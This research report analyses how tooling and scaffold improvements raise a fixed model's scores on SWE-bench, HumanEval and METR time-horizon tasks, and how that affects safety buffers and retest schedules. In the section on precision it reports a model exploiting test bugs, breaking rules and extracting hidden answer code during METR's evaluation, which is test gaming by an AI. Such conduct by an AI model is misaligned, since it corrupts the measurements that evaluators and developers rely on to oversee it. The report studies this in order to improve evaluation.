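### Which scores reach the leaderboard

Martinez and Franch warn that a team may test several models and submit only the best result. A team could do the same with versions of its scaffold. Failed attempts to improve an agent would then not appear on the leaderboard, and the record could only stay level or rise.

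EPAM's series is also unusual in how much its scores changed. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which a team had submitted the same scaffold and model more than once. The scores differed by 116 tasks in EPAM's case and by 13, 15, 27 and 41 in the others. A forecaster who had used the median case would have found a difference of 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, and the later submission might not have been the better one.

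Luck could explain the smallest of these differences, the gaps of 13 and 15 tasks, but not the gap of 116. An unchanged agent's score can vary by up to about 11 tasks between runs by chance alone, so the best of four runs would beat its average by about that much.

Builders can also tune a scaffold to the test, since the 500 tasks are public. The SWE-bench team makes general fixes to its own minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, but does not adjust it to raise scores. Other entrants have no such rule, so part of the gain in their scores may disappear on new tasks.

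*Raven* (2026) measured how much of the gain from tuning a scaffold carries over to new tasks. An automated search chose a scaffold for Qwen3.6-27B using one set of tasks, with the model's weights fixed, and then tested it on tasks the search had never used. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2, though the SWE-bench Verified result comes from only 26 tasks. Tuning can therefore produce improvements that carry over to similar tasks, but readers can't tell from a leaderboard entry whether an improvement does so or applies only to the test.

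Missing and wrong model labels also make the series harder to assemble. Of the 133 entries, 18 name no model, and others combine several. The highest Claude 3.5 Sonnet score in Liu and colleagues' data is 317 tasks, or 63.4%, which matches the score of an agent called AgentScope. Martinez and Franch found that AgentScope also used Qwen2.5, and they credit some of its success to fine-tuning that model. Counting AgentScope as a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent therefore attributes some of the gain from fine-tuning to the scaffold.

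Leaderboard dates can also be misleading. SWE-bench Verified came out on 13 August 2024, yet its leaderboard lists SWE-agent with GPT-4 under 2 April of that year. The maintainers had copied the date from an older leaderboard, SWE-bench Lite, where the same agent already appeared.

### HumanEval in 2022 and 2023

To estimate compute-equivalent gain, Lifland and colleagues collected an older series with more data points, the HumanEval scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with several scaffolds. In CodeT, the model writes tests and uses them to choose among its own answers. Parsel breaks a problem into small functions, and Reflexion has the model review its failed attempts before trying again. The table gives log-odds in brackets.

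| Scaffold | Method published | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Inference compute, relative to one plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.1% (−0.08) | About 79% (1.32) | 1 |
| CodeT | July 2022 | | 81.1% (1.46) | 32 |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 56.9% (0.28) | | Unknown |
| Parsel with CodeT | December 2022 | | 85.1% (1.74) | About 32 |
| Reflexion | March 2023 | 68.1% (0.76) | 91.0% (2.31) | About 30 |
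| LATS | October 2023 | 86.9% (1.89) | 94.4% (2.82) | 80 to 168 |

Sorted by publication date, GPT-4's scores rise at a nearly steady rate. A line through the first three scaffolds' scores predicts 94.9% for October 2023, and LATS scored 94.4%. GPT-3.5's scores fit a steady rate less well. A line through its ReAct and Reflexion scores predicts 80.7%, about six points too low.

However, these are the dates when the methods came out, and the tests came later. CodeT and Parsel both appeared before OpenAI released GPT-4, and researchers tested them on GPT-4 in May 2023. All three scaffold scores for GPT-3.5 come from October 2023. The climb from 57% to 87% therefore estimates how GPT-3.5 would have improved if someone had tested each method as soon as it came out, rather than showing a steady rise in its published scores. This is close to what a forecaster wants, but it assumes that people would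 have applied each method equally well at the time.

Inference compute rose along with the scores. LATS uses roughly three to six times as much as Reflexion, so part of the last gain comes from the extra compute. More compute alone doesn't explain the whole series, though. When researchers let GPT-4 write 128 plain answers and counted a problem as solved if any one was right, it solved 84.1%. Parsel with CodeT had to submit a single answer, and solved 85.1% with about a quarter of the compute.

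Whether GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 also depends on which baseline is used for GPT-4. Four papers tested it without a scaffold and reported 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, and the table uses their average. GPT-4's total gain from that average is 1.50 in log-odds, compared with 1.97 for GPT-3.5, which fits the view that stronger models gain less. GPT-4's gain would be 2.1 from a baseline of 67%, slightly more than GPT-3.5's, and 0.9 from a baseline of 87%.

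By the end, GPT-4 had almost no room to improve on HumanEval. At 94.4%, it was failing about nine of the 164 problems. Solving one more would have raised its log-odds by 0.12, about as much as scaffold improvements added in six weeks at the average pace. A later scaffold could have improved GPT-4 considerably on harder work without visibly changing its HumanEval score.

### Series from 2025 and 2026

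Among newer records, Ben Sghaier and colleagues' flat series for Qwen3-Next-80B in Qwen Code comes closest to a dated series for a fixed model. It improves on the leaderboards because the same researchers ran every release and reported the bad ones along with the good. Published comparisons on Terminal-Bench usually give undated scores for one model in several scaffolds, so they can't add a second series.

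Epoch AI came close to testing tooling with the model held fixed when it reran key models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. But its update changed more than the scaffold, so the rise in scores doesn't measure the effect of tooling alone. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the earlier results.

In several recent experiments, one AI model repeatedly rewrites the scaffold around another. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the scaffold around GPT-5.4 for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 45.5% to 63.6%, a gain of 0.74 in log-odds. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 55 tasks, which would mean GPT-5.4 solved ten more tasks than before.

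All the models that *HarnessX* tested on SWE-bench reached their best scores in the second or third round, and then their scores fell. On a customer-service benchmark, one agent lost 14 points in the seventh round, after a series of similar edits, and recovered by the ninth. A leaderboard that kept only the best scores would show neither decline.

Claude Opus 5 did similar work on Terminal-Bench in *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing whether AI agents can improve AI systems. Opus 5's tests exposed problems with how the scaffold managed the shell, handled cut-off output and dealt with repetitive loops. Fixing these raised the score from 6 to 10 out of 30 tasks without changing the underlying model's weights. A gain of four tasks could easily be luck, and Opus 5 had used the same tasks to find the problems.

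Progress in these experiments is measured in rounds instead of months, so they can't provide a yearly rate, but they suggest that the rate depends on how hard people search. If an automated search can find most of the available gain in three rounds, a new model's score could jump within days of its release and then stay flat, whereas human builders might have taken half a year to make the same improvement. A forecaster using the older leaderboard series would then expect the gains too late.

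### Faulty tasks and the ceiling

Scores flatten as they approach the highest score a benchmark allows, and that maximum is uncertain for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions because of implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

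The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks had errors. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model had struggled with, so the unaudited tasks may also contain errors.

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve any of the 82 tasks, the real maximum was 418, and the official score understates how close EPAM's agent came to it. Recalculating the log-odds from 418 tasks raises the fitted rate by about 30%, from 2.9 to 3.8 a year. The forecast for the last version would still be too high, so the slowdown remains.

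Other errors raise scores. Martinez and Franch cite a study of three agents on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests were wrong. Models may also have been trained on the answers. Claude Mythos reportedly scored 93.9%, which means it failed at most 31 tasks and passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. It probably could not have passed so many tests that require unstated details without exposure to some of the original fixes. Scaffolds that help a model recall or look up a known fix would then raise scores only on this benchmark.

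OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. A new series on SWE-bench Pro would therefore start with the same problem.

### Whether any of the rates is stable

The next table puts the dated series on one scale. Each check predicts the last score from the earlier ones.

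| Series | Period | Fitted rise in log-odds per year | Predicted last score | Actual last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM's agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 to February 2025 | 2.9 | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's score, then EPAM's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 to February 2025 | 1.7 | 63.7% | 62.8% |
| HumanEval scaffolds, GPT-3.5 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 1.6 | 80.7% | 86.9% |
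| HumanEval scaffolds, GPT-4 | July 2022 to October 2023 | 1.1 | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen Code releases, Qwen3-Next-80B | A few months | No significant trend | | |

The results give some reasonable support for a steady rate between 1 and 2 in log-odds a year, since the three middle rates are fairly close and two of the series pass their check. That support is limited because each check involves a single score. The first two rows share their last two scores, so comparing them shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The SWE-bench series that passed did so only when other teams' entries were excluded, and its rate fails once the period extends to September 2025. GPT-4's HumanEval series passed using method dates in place of test dates, and its budget rose several-fold at the end.

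The Claude 3.5 Sonnet results count against the view that gains are small. Even if a change of model explains EPAM's first rise, the agent gained another 37 tasks in ten weeks. Qwen Code's flat record fits that view better, and we would expect this difference if the rate of gain depended on the model, the builder and the effort. Builders left each model within about a year, so none of the series follows one model for long enough to show whether gains shrink as it ages.

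None of these series supports a stable yearly rate of improvement. However, the SWE-bench results show that a developer can underestimate a new model's capability by a wide margin at release. Anthropic's own scaffold scored 49% with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four months later an outside company had reached 62.8% with a model of the same name.

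## What task horizons and token budgets say about tooling gains

A gain in percentage points or log-odds shows that a new scaffold helped a model, but gives little sense of how much that matters. Time horizons let a forecaster estimate how many months of model progress would have produced the same gain. But a new scaffold can lengthen a model's horizon just by using more tokens, so a fair comparison requires equal token budgets.

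### From human task times to a 50% point

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no successful human run for a task, a researcher estimates the time instead. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. METR (2026) gives the formula as:

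p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports values from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

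Because σ converts log-odds into a probability, β(ln h − ln t) is the model's log-odds of success. A scaffold that adds a constant δ to the log-odds on every task therefore multiplies the horizon by e^(δ/β). When β is 0.6, adding 0.36 to the log-odds raises a 30% success rate to 38% and makes the horizon about 1.8 times as long.

The result depends on β, which a few failures can distort. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people minutes. When METR counted all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The curve became steeper, with a β of about 0.9, so the same gain of 0.36 would make the horizon only 1.5 times as long.

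### Why the published trend is not a tooling trend

METR's chart plots models' time horizons against their release dates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff use a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model, fix any spurious failures, and then run the full test with limits on tokens and time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the models with its own general scaffold. METR normally measures each model once, close to its release, so the chart, like most public trend lines, doesn't show how much new tooling helps an older model.

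In January 2026, METR measured some old models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes (METR, 2026). These changes don't isolate the effect of tooling, because METR had also expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised many of the old ones. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

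### Converting a tooling gain into months

The trend is still useful as a yardstick. If a new scaffold lengthens a fixed model's horizon from h₁ to h₂, and new models double the horizon every D months, then:

gain in months = D × log₂(h₂/h₁)

A 25% longer horizon is about 0.32 of a doubling, which equals 1.3 months of model progress if horizons double every 4 months, or 2.3 months if they double every 7.

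D depends on the period used to estimate it. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In early October, according to Metavert, METR's data file gave 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is within the range of METR's earlier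 estimates.

| Period | Doubling time | Value of a 25% longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 63 days |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 42 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 29 days |
| November 2026 update, as the press reported it | About 110 days | 35 days |

The same scaffold improvement can be worth one or two months of model progress, depending on which part of the trend a forecaster uses. A recent period suits a current model better, because the question is how soon new models would catch up with the current one using the improved scaffold.

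METR's January work also includes a small fixed-model comparison on which to try the conversion. METR was moving from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, and it ran five models in both on the old task suite. The last column assumes a doubling time of four months.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Difference in months of model progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −2.5 |
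| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +0.3 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −0.4 |

Much of this is noise. When METR repeated the test with three of the models on the larger suite, o3 scored 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, so its one-month loss disappeared. But a task-by-task comparison on the old suite found that GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Comparing two scaffolds task by task can therefore reveal differences that the wide intervals around each horizon hide.

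### How precise the months are

METR's 228-task suite has few very long tasks. It contains 31 that should take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that five tasks take 16 hours or more. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, and in February METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

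A handful of tasks can also move a shorter horizon. When METR removed the public tasks from its analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few RE-Bench problems. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the suite that METR used for most of 2025, which had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of that year's best models lay. A developer who trained a model heavily on those kinds of tasks, or a builder who tuned a scaffold to them, could lengthen the measured horizon substantially with one or two extra successes.

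The fitting method also affects the measured horizon. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is enough to cancel a 25% gain from tooling. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower these horizons by up to 35%.

Some of these errors matter less for a comparison between scaffolds. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor also leaves the ratio between two scaffolds' horizons unchanged when both attempt the same tasks, although luck on a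 few long tasks can still distort that ratio.

The conversion also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's change from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 is within this flat range, so the 2.5 months in the table probably exaggerate a small difference in ability. The same problem would affect most tests of new tooling on models from 2023 or 2024.

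Cheating can outweigh all of these effects. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
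| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest values equals more than 18 months of model progress. METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. A new scaffold could therefore seem to lengthen a model's horizon just by making it more likely to cheat, unless reviewers check the runs from the old and new scaffolds equally carefully.

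Progress on benchmark tasks may not match progress on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates both the length of real research tasks that AI can do and how fast that length is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

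That is far below a work week, which supports Naam's claim about the level. But it implies a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, and the conversion into months uses only the rate. The estimate is crude because each curve has only two points, and Naam's argument about growth is based on horizons at 80% success rather than 50%.

### When a better scaffold is a bigger budget

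Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that rising inference compute inflated their estimate of post-training gains, and time horizons have the same problem. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures capability as a function of the compute an agent may spend on a task. On software tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On AISI's short cyberattack exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after spending at least 10 million tokens.

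AISI compared the time a human needs for each of 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, and found that longer tasks needed more tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon. One simulated attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

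At the frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months, so the larger budget had the same effect as about 13 months of model progress.

On average over that range, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by nearly 60%, or about three months of progress. A scaffold that used twice as many tokens could therefore appear to be about three months ahead without any improvement in its design. But extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Later releases of Qwen Code also used more tokens without a significant rise in success. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example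 by running code.

The token budget also affects the doubling time used to convert a tooling gain into months of progress. For models from the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5, so a 25% tooling gain would equal 0.8 months of progress instead of 1.3. A forecaster should therefore take the doubling time from tests with about the same budget as the scaffold comparison.

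The October 2026 study *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* shows how hard it can be to tell better design from extra spending. It changed one instruction in a Codex-based agent to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no hints about the task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, while Terminal-Bench scores barely changed.

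The change also increased token use. The pause may have made the agent reconsider a bad approach, or the restart may have kept it working longer. The study does not separate these two explanations, and it states that its results don't show better performance for the same number of tokens.

### Equal budgets for an old and a new scaffold

A forecaster can separate the effect of scaffold design from that of token use by running the same model in both scaffolds at several equal token budgets. Suppose the older scaffold normally stops after 2 million tokens per task and the newer one after 8 million. The horizons in this example are invented, and the last column again assumes a doubling time of four months.

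| Budget per task | Older scaffold | Newer scaffold | Gain at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1 hour | 1.25 hours | 1.3 months |
| 8 million tokens | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.3 months |
| 32 million tokens | 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 2.3 months |

If each scaffold ran at its normal budget, the horizon would rise from 1 hour to 2.5 hours, an apparent gain of 5.3 months. But the older scaffold's horizon doubles when its budget rises from 2 million to 8 million tokens, so 4 of those months come from the larger budget and only 1.3 from better design. The newer scaffold's advantage grows at 32 million tokens, which means it also makes better use of a large budget, so no single number would describe the gain from better design.

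The budget has to count every token the model processes, including tokens used by subagents and text the scaffold resends at each step. Otherwise a scaffold that uses many uncounted tokens would look efficient. Reporting the cost in dollars as well would help, since providers often charge less for repeated text.

One way to save compute is to run each scaffold once at the largest budget and count any run that hasn't finished by, say, 2 million tokens as a failure at that budget. METR (2026) plotted performance against token budget this way when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. But it also told the agents how many tokens they had left, and an agent told it has 32 million may start with a slower plan than one told it has 2 million. At least some of the smaller budgets therefore need separate runs.

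The older scaffold may also stop long before it reaches the token limit, and then raising the limit changes nothing. In that case, the forecaster could restart it with the unused tokens and let the model choose which answer to submit, without access to the scoring. If the older scaffold with restarts matches the newer one, the newer one's advantage came mainly from continuing to work. The same control could help explain the gain from the stop-and-report instruction.

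METR's comparison came close to this design. It gave both of each model's scaffolds the same budget and included one further run at four times that budget. But the scaffolds were in use at the same time, so the comparison could not measure progress from an older scaffold to a newer one. METR normally runs about 1,000 attempts for one time-horizon measurement, so testing two scaffolds at three budgets would take around 6,000. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which could reduce the compute needed.

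Estimating a yearly rate would require repeating the test on the same weights with each year's new scaffolds. Developers often withdraw old models, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January. Using an open-weight model would avoid that problem.

Extra tokens help someone misuse a model, just as a better scaffold does, so a forecast of what the model could do later has to include both. The two gains need separate estimates because the gain from extra tokens depends on what a user can afford, and falling prices can increase it even if nobody improves the scaffold.

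## Turning a rate into a safety buffer

The leaderboard records don't support a single yearly rate of improvement for a fixed model, but a developer who relies on a safety buffer still has to choose its size. Any choice of buffer and retest date implies a guess about how much tooling improvements will raise the model's performance before the retest.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous holds until the next test if:

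s + g + e < T

Here s is the measured score, g is the forecast gain from better tooling before the next test, e is an allowance for error in the forecast, and T is the danger threshold. The developer can add these terms if they are all in log-odds.

The score s depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and any ability they missed will show up later as a gain. The score also has sampling error. A score of 30% has a standard error of 0.22 in log-odds on a test of 100 tasks and 0.10 on a test of 500. If the model solves nothing, the log-odds are undefined, so the evaluators need to use an upper limit on the success rate. If it fails all of 60 independent tasks, they can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 5%.

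The gain g is the yearly rate multiplied by the length of the interval in years. The interval ends when the developer can act on the next result, not when the next test starts. If tests start every six months and take a month to run and analyse, the interval is seven months.

The threshold T is also an estimate, since evaluators may set it from the scores of a small group of people. If those scores vary widely, a cautious developer would set T at the lower end of the range.

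### An allowance for one new model

Suppose a forecaster has measured how much a year of new tooling helped n earlier models. The average gain is ḡ, and the gains have a standard deviation of σ. The forecaster could calculate two upper limits:

Limit for the average gain = ḡ + kσ/√n

Limit for one new model's gain = ḡ + kσ√(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier k sets the level of confidence and is larger for small samples. The first limit covers only the error in the average, which shrinks towards zero as the forecaster adds more models. The second limit, the upper end of a prediction interval, also covers the difference between one model and the average, which remains however many models the forecaster studies.

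For example, if five models gained 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in log-odds, the average gain would be 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.27. The table gives both limits at 95% confidence for these five models and for 50 models with the same average and standard deviation.

| | 5 earlier models | 50 earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the average gain | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Limit for one new model's gain | 1.04 | 0.86 |

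Suppose the new model is 0.85 below the danger threshold and there are only five earlier models. The buffer appears large enough under the limit for the average, but it is too small under the limit for a new model. With five models, the forecast g is 0.4 and the allowance e should be 0.64, so the allowance is larger than the forecast.

If a scaffold's benefit depends heavily on the model, σ is large and so is the allowance. The calculation also assumes that gains follow a bell curve and that the new model resembles the earlier ones. A few very large gains, or a new kind of model, would make the limit too low. Even if the assumptions hold, a developer who applies a 95% limit to 20 models should expect about one of them to exceed it.

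The best data for this calculation would be a developer's own record of each model's score before release and the best score anyone later achieved with the same weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 49% in Anthropic's scaffold to 62.8% in EPAM's, or 0.56 in log-odds, would be one entry. The developer would need entries for several models to estimate σ.

### How long a 20-point gap lasts

If a model scores 30% and the danger threshold is 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points, or 0.85 in log-odds. The next table shows how long that gap would last at several rates of improvement, and the highest score a model could have today and still stay below 50% for six months. Neither column includes an allowance for error.

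| Assumed rate | Log-odds per year | Time until a 30% model reaches 50% | Highest starting score for a six-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2024 scaffolds | 0.36 | 28 months | 46% |
| Upper end of METR's margin of error | 0.69 | 15 months | 41% |
| EPAM's second version to its third | 1.6 | 6 months | 31% |
| EPAM's first version to its third | 3.1 | 3 months | 18% |

At the pace of METR's scaffolds, the buffer would last more than two years. EPAM's agent gained 0.95, more than the whole buffer, in the less than four months between its first and last submissions. Some of that gain may reflect a change of model, but at the rate of the later rise alone, the buffer would last about six months.

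Both cases are only illustrations, because they come from ordinary benchmarks that didn't measure the kind of ability that would make a model dangerous. A developer using the slower rate from METR could accept a score of 46% and wait six months, while one using the fastest rate from EPAM would have to stop at 18%. The evidence doesn't show which rate would be right for a test of, say, cyberattacks.

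### The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning and that level, measured in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better training techniques. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling.

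Anthropic based the sixfold buffer on its testing schedule, not on any trend in tooling. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. It suggested that more dangerous models might later need a larger buffer to account for the pace of post-training improvements.

Published growth rates for post-training enhancements still allow a rough check of the buffer. A model that Anthropic finished training just below the warning level would have the full factor of six left for later gains.

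| Yearly growth from post-training enhancements | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Anthropic's informal estimate) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 20 months |
| 4 times (lowest SaferAI slope) | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 months |
| 10 times (central SaferAI slope) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 9 months |
| 40 times (highest SaferAI slope) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | Just under 6 months |

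With tests every three months, the buffer would have been large enough for a finished model at any of these rates. But a model still in training could have grown almost fourfold in effective compute since its last test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 in the buffer. At the central SaferAI slope, post-training enhancements would use that up in about two months. This may overstate the problem, because the slope includes fine-tuning, and effective compute already includes some of the same gains.

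If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already in use, it also planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

It was harder to show that a test gave its warning with a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques such as chain of thought and choosing the best of several answers.

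Anthropic judged the risk from these omissions to be low. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team said the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but the models were so far from the thresholds that this didn't matter. A wide gap can therefore protect against poor elicitation even if its exact size is unknown, but this protection weakens as models approach the thresholds.

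### Buffer and retest rules since then

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer relies on a numerical buffer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a general duty to include a safety margin. The table compares both with Anthropic's first policy.

| | Buffer | Regular schedule | What prompts an earlier review |
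|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold, in effective compute | Tests every 3 months | A fourfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No number | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
| European Commission, 2025 | An "appropriate" margin | An updated report at least every 6 months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | A material change, including new tools or more inference compute |

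Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on a given date, including older ones. They must include test results for each model, but the policy doesn't specifically require Anthropic to rerun old tests with new scaffolds. Reviews between reports follow the release or internal use of new models, so an outside company's new scaffold for an existing model would not by itself require one.

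The European code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that follow the code must consider how a model might improve after testing, whether the tests underestimated it, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. These considerations correspond closely to the forecast gain and the allowance for error. Each company chooses the size of its margin, but must explain it to the EU's AI Office and list foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. A framework outline by METR (2025), based partly on the code, also calls for appropriate safety margins without giving a number.

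The code also requires companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. This forecast concerns the next model, not how much the current one could improve with better tooling.

Under the six-month reporting rule, a company doesn't have to send an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last one. But better outside tooling may make a model more capable without the company noticing, and the company may need a new test to find out. The code partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor models after release, with suggested methods that include checking public leaderboards and searching software repositories.

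METR connected a buffer to measured gains more directly. Its example evaluation protocol, an early working draft, suggests a margin for later enhancements. The *Autonomy Evals Guide* presents the accompanying research on elicitation as a way to roughly predict the effect of those enhancements. But the experiment's 8-point gain from scaffolds was not statistically significant, so it could support only a provisional margin.

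OpenAI starts from the same uncertainty and treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It plans frequent automated tests and less frequent, more thorough ones. A lower bound gives a reason for a buffer but doesn't determine its size. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the European code and a Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

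A company can also act before a test gives a definite result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. This approach avoids forecasting exactly when a model will cross the threshold, but it depends on experts recognising when the model is close enough to cause concern.

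### Shorter intervals

A developer can rely less on a forecast by testing more often. If tooling adds 1.6 in log-odds a year, it adds 0.8 over six months and 0.4 over three. Testing every three months instead of every six therefore raises the highest acceptable score from 31% to 40%, again without an allowance for error. If the yearly rate is the main source of uncertainty, halving the interval also halves the part of the allowance that covers it.

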